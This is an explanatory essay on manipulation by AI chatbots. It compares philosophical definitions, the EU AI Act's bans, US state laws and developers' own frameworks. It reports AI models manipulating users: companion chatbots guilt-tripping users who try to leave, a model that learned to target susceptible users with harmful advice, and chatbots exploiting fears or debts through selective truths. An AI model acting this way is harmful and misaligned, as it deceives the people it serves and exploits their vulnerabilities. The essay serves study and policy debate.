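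A child and a nurse should get different answers to a question about painkillers, so a difference between answers doesn't prove wrongdoing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* points out that auditing these systems is difficult without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. An auditor who found that lonely travellers got more recommendations for a sponsor's hotel could document the pattern, but would need the company's records to find out whether anyone intended it.

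## Where do ethics and law draw the line?

A doctor usually knows far more about an illness than the patient does, yet few people would call ordinary medical advice manipulative. A large asymmetry is therefore not enough to make influence manipulative, and philosophers disagree about what else it takes. If manipulation is hidden influence, a company can avoid it by telling users what its chatbot is trying to do, but that disclosure may not be enough if manipulation means leaving people with false beliefs or misplaced emotions.

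### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. A persuader offers reasons and a coercer removes the alternatives, but in both cases the person knows what is going on and can take it into account. A manipulator interferes without the person's knowledge, so people who find out later may feel that they acted for someone else's reasons.

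In one example from Susser and colleagues, friends parade martinis in front of someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. This isn't manipulation, because the person can see the temptation and decide what to do about it. In another example, friends secretly plan to share articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them. The person decides not to drink and would agree that this is the better choice, but Susser and colleagues still count it as manipulation because the friends hid their plan.

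Susser and colleagues consider influence manipulative only if someone intentionally hides it. Manipulators usually also exploit some weakness and often target a particular person, but neither is required. Targeting makes manipulation more effective and therefore more worrying. Uber, for example, told drivers who tried to log off that they were close to an earnings goal. The drivers could see this pressure, so it isn't manipulation by this standard. It might be if Uber secretly timed such messages around a driver's unpaid bills.

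People commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are hard to miss, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). The companion chatbots that begged users not to leave are a similar case. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who notices a guilt trip either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or can resist it and gives in for a bad reason. This reply keeps their definition of manipulation simple but excludes some of the most blatant tactics of companion apps.

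The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at the state the influence leaves a person in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs should be true, that emotions should suit the situation, and that people should pay attention to what matters for their choice. He defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone fall short of these standards. Even an obvious guilt trip counts if it makes a person feel guiltier than they should. In 2025 Noggle broadened the account to cover influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against one's better judgement.

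Susser and colleagues object that Noggle's original account can't explain why the articles about alcohol were manipulative even though they led to a better decision. The account also needs a standard for what is true or fitting. Noggle originally used the manipulator's own view, while other philosophers prefer an objective standard, which is easier to apply to a chatbot because nobody has to establish what the chatbot believes.

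Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, offer four axes for describing an AI system's influence rather than a single definition:

| Axis | What to ask | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Did changing people earn the system more reward in training? | A system may never act on an incentive |
| Intent | Does the system behave as if it were planning to influence the person? | Researchers have no agreed test for this |
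| Covertness | How unaware is the person of the way the system is trying to change them? | Even designers don't fully understand their systems |
| Harm | Is the person worse off than they would have been otherwise? | Someone has to decide what "otherwise" means and which changes are bad |

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. But they consider incentives crucial in practice, because a developer who changes a system's rewards may stop it from learning to manipulate.

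### Four test cases

Applied to four cases, the accounts give these verdicts:

| Case | Hidden influence | Induced mistakes | Four axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor recommends an operation and explains why | No | No | Neither covert nor harmful |
| A tutoring system adapts to each mistake | No, if it is only trying to teach | No | Strong incentive to change the student, but no harm |
| A chatbot tells one listener only carefully chosen truths | Yes, if it hides the selection | Yes, if the listener gets a false picture | Covert, and harmful if the listener ends up worse off |
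| A system manipulates though nobody intended it | No, because nobody meant to hide anything | Yes, on the 2025 version | Incentive, covertness and harm, with intent in dispute |

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate, though the two figures mean the same. A surgeon who picks the wording for its effect is influencing patients in a way they probably won't notice. The surgeon has to mention one figure first, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this doesn't excuse choosing it for its effect. A passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't justify shoving a rival out of the door.

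When a student keeps making the same error with fractions, tutoring software assigns more exercises on it, and the student doesn't know how the software chose them. Susser and colleagues don't require people to understand every mechanism, as long as their ordinary assumptions hold. The student assumes the exercises are there to teach. If the company secretly chose exercises to frustrate students into buying extra lessons, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden.

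Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to keep another person from boarding a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. A rail company's chatbot could do the same to a user who had once mentioned a fear of flying. If the chatbot disclosed at the start that it worked for the rail company and would present only one side, its influence would be largely in the open, so Susser and colleagues would have little reason to call it manipulation. It could still be manipulation on Noggle's account, because the user might end up far more afraid of flying than the risk justifies.

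**The unintended case.** Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model that singled out susceptible users for harmful advice, though nobody had told it to. If manipulation requires intent, this doesn't count. That seems a poor result, since the users are no better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative by the philosopher Michael Klenk, who defines manipulation as influence without concern for whether the method shows people good reasons. A developer who rewarded approval without checking how the model was getting it could then be responsible. This definition fits chatbots trained on user reactions better than one that requires intent.

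A gap in knowledge is not manipulation by itself in any of these cases, but it makes manipulation easier. A chatbot that has no information about a user can't choose the true fact that will frighten that user most.

### Can developers build a definition into a machine?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that manipulation can be defined precisely enough for a developer to train an AI system never to do it. He is concerned with future systems that are much more capable than people and could exploit any gap between a definition and what people meant by it.

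If Bob lies about what a button does and somebody presses it, people ordinarily attribute the act to Bob's will, not the presser's. Byrnes argues that this way of thinking treats a person's will as having no causes. But every desire has causes, including biology, circumstances and other people. The better a system can predict how a conversation will change someone, the less sense it makes to separate that person's own wishes from the system's influence.

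Byrnes considers several substitutes and finds a problem with each. Penalising an AI for changing what people want, compared with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, would also penalise it for giving them true information that changes what they want. Building an AI that informs people without aiming for any particular conclusion would rule out a good tutor, because explaining something new and difficult requires aiming for the listener to understand it.

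One reader replied that a natural rule against manipulation probably does exist. In the reader's view, a general intelligence has to split large problems into smaller ones and would achieve little if the parts working on them kept overwriting each other's goals, so it must have found a way to prevent this. The reader conceded that we can't tell from this argument what the rule is, and Byrnes answered that human minds aren't made of such separate parts.

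A more modest and seemingly stronger reply is that some cases are clear and people can judge the others. A user could tell an AI to avoid anything the user would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. Byrnes's critics disagreed among themselves about how well this would work. An AI with a goal of its own might look for influence the user wouldn't object to, or steer the user away from asking. People's judgement is also inconsistent, as Smith and colleagues found when two researchers labelled manipulative tactics. Human judgement may be good enough for training and testing today's chatbots, but it is a weak safeguard against a system that can predict and shape it.

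According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a right against manipulation. He argues that an approximate definition of manipulation is enough for law if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

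- **Technique:** it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distortion of behaviour:** these techniques aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- **Significant harm:** the decision causes significant harm to someone or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain each condition but don't bind the courts. A subliminal technique escapes conscious awareness, like an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. A purposefully manipulative technique undermines a person's free choice, and the Commission's examples include highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal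 data. The ban can also apply if people notice the influence but can't resist it, so EU law, unlike Susser and colleagues' account, doesn't require the influence to be hidden.

The European Commission doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully" in the ban. A system can fall under the ban because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or learned to exploit human feedback. If the manipulation is incidental, the system falls outside the ban as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against likely harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces how lawmakers extended the ban from subliminal techniques to manipulation and deception, and from intended effects to unintended ones.

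The distortion of behaviour has to be substantial. To judge this, the European Commission borrows a test from consumer law, under which a practice must be likely to change an average consumer's decision. When manipulation is closely tailored, authorities can consider its effect on the particular person instead. Without this option, a chatbot that manipulated only a few susceptible users could be found not to distort behaviour substantially.

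Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are too minor to count. *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) criticises the term as ambiguous. Requiring significant harm also makes the ban much narrower than most philosophical accounts, according to which manipulation can wrong people even if it benefits them.

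Under *Recital 29*, in the AI Act's introductory text, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Medical treatment is also permissible if it follows the law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent, so the doctor in the test case faces little risk under the Act.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. A system can break this rule without using hidden or deceptive techniques if it exploits the vulnerability in a way that distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The list does not include loneliness or gullibility, so a lonely adult would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) unless the loneliness was part of a situation that the list covers.

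Later changes to Article 5 do not seem to have affected its rules on manipulation. The compliance guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material that was not in the original text, but it describes the same conditions for manipulation. Companies that break any of the Article 5 bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

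### Two of the cases under EU law

Suppose a lender's chatbot learns that a user can't pay a bill and recommends an expensive loan. It truthfully mentions how quickly the money will arrive and how low the first payment is, but leaves out the total cost. The European Commission points out that the EU's highest court, in a consumer case, held that accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. If the user would have refused the loan after seeing the total cost, and the debt does serious financial damage, the chatbot could well fall under Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) might also apply if the user's money troubles count as a specific economic situation.

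If the chatbot uses equally selective truths to win support for a bus lane, significant harm is hard to identify, and the ban almost certainly doesn't apply. The same is true of most political persuasion that researchers have measured. The AI Act probably wouldn't cover a shopping chatbot that secretly promotes certain books either. Ordinary consumer law is more likely to cover it, because the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices doesn't require significant harm, only that a misleading practice is likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't.

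In the unintended case, the model's encouragement of drug use could do serious harm, and the European Commission includes learning to exploit human feedback among its examples. The provider's best defence would be that the behaviour was incidental and that the provider had taken precautions. Authorities would ask whether the provider could have foreseen the harm. Researchers demonstrated this kind of targeting in 2024, so a provider that tests its model only with average users would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A court might still give more weight to the word "purposefully" than the Commission does, especially since the Commission wants the bans read narrowly.

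### Sensitive data, political advertising and design

Other EU laws restrict what a persuader may know about its audience. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their health, religion, sexual orientation or political opinions. It also bans showing minors advertisements based on profiling. The law covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it is less clear how far it applies to private chats with an assistant.

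The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Campaigns may target online political advertisements at a person only with data they collected from that person, who must have explicitly consented to this use. They may not use sensitive data for profiling at all. Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. The regulation is easier to apply to a campaign's paid messages than to the ordinary answers of a chatbot slanted by its own company.

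The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would address manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before the act could bind companies.

### US state laws

American consumer law already prohibits deceptive business practices, and most of these rules don't formally require proof of intent, as Carroll and colleagues note. Several states passed more specific rules in 2025:

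| State | Main rule |
|---|---|
| California | Companion chatbots must make clear that they are AI if users could be misled, have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts, and remind known minors to take breaks |
| New York | Companion chatbots must regularly remind users that they are not human and have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots may not use what a person types to choose or customise advertisements |
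| Texas | Nobody may develop or deploy AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime |

Reminders that a chatbot is an AI are unlikely to reduce persuasion much, because AI labels had little effect in experiments. Utah's rule addresses the asymmetry more directly, because it prevents advertisers from benefiting from what people confide. The Texas rule requires intent, so it would not cover a system that learned from its users' ratings to encourage self-harm.

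### Developers' own rules

AI companies also set limits for themselves. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds for severe risks. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model could therefore be very persuasive in ordinary conversations and remain below the threshold.

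Google DeepMind's tests measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether it changes what people believe and do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used this approach with more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model used manipulative techniques when told to, but how often it used them did not reliably predict how well they worked, so a developer who only counts them could misjudge the danger.

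In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would deal with it through its rules for users and for its models' behaviour. The 2025 version of its Model Spec allows general political persuasion but forbids content aimed at manipulating the views of specific individuals or groups. This draws the line at targeting, although generic political messages were almost as persuasive as tailored ones in the largest experiments.

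Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, permits Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. The rule on emotional appeals resembles Noggle's standard for emotions, and the one on disclosure resembles the test of hidden influence. Both apply to Claude's own attempts to influence people, but a user can still ask it for a one-sided essay, which others may then read without knowing how it was produced.

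### A ban on feedback loops for persuasion

In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Louis Rosenberg, who described persuasive chatbots as feedback loops, urges governments to go further and ban AI systems that use people's verbal and emotional reactions in real time to persuade them. Under such a ban, a sales chatbot could still make its case, but it could not change tactics when a customer hesitated. Rosenberg also criticised the AI Act for not mentioning conversational AI. The Commission's guidelines have since used chatbots in many of their examples, but they don't ban these feedback loops.

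Such a ban would be easier to enforce than Article 5 in one respect. Regulators could inspect a company's system to check whether it uses people's reactions to choose its next attempt at persuasion. They would not have to prove that a technique was deceptive or that somebody suffered significant harm.

However, many useful systems rely on the same loop. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. A fitness app may likewise need to learn which reminders work.

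Rosenberg's proposal covers only persuasion, so a tutor could still adapt its explanations of fractions. But a tutor that talks a discouraged student out of giving up is persuading, and so is a health app that convinces a patient to keep taking their medicine. Taken literally, a ban on using people's verbal reactions would even stop a chatbot from answering an objection, which is part of reasoning with someone. The proposal would still let a chatbot send everyone the same long list of claims, even though the volume of claims seems to explain more of AI's persuasive power than tailoring does.

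A narrower rule could depend on who chooses the goal. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommendation system to get them to learn more maths. The law could allow individually targeted persuasion when the user has chosen the goal and can change it, and ban it when an advertiser or campaign pursues a goal the user hasn't accepted. Some cases would remain difficult, such as an insurer's app that encourages walking both to improve the user's health and to reduce the insurer's costs.

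Lawmakers could also start by restricting the use of bodily signals, which a tutor or health coach often doesn't need. The AI Act already bans systems that infer people's emotions from such signals at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Extending that ban to sales and political campaigns would still let chatbots respond to what people choose to tell them.
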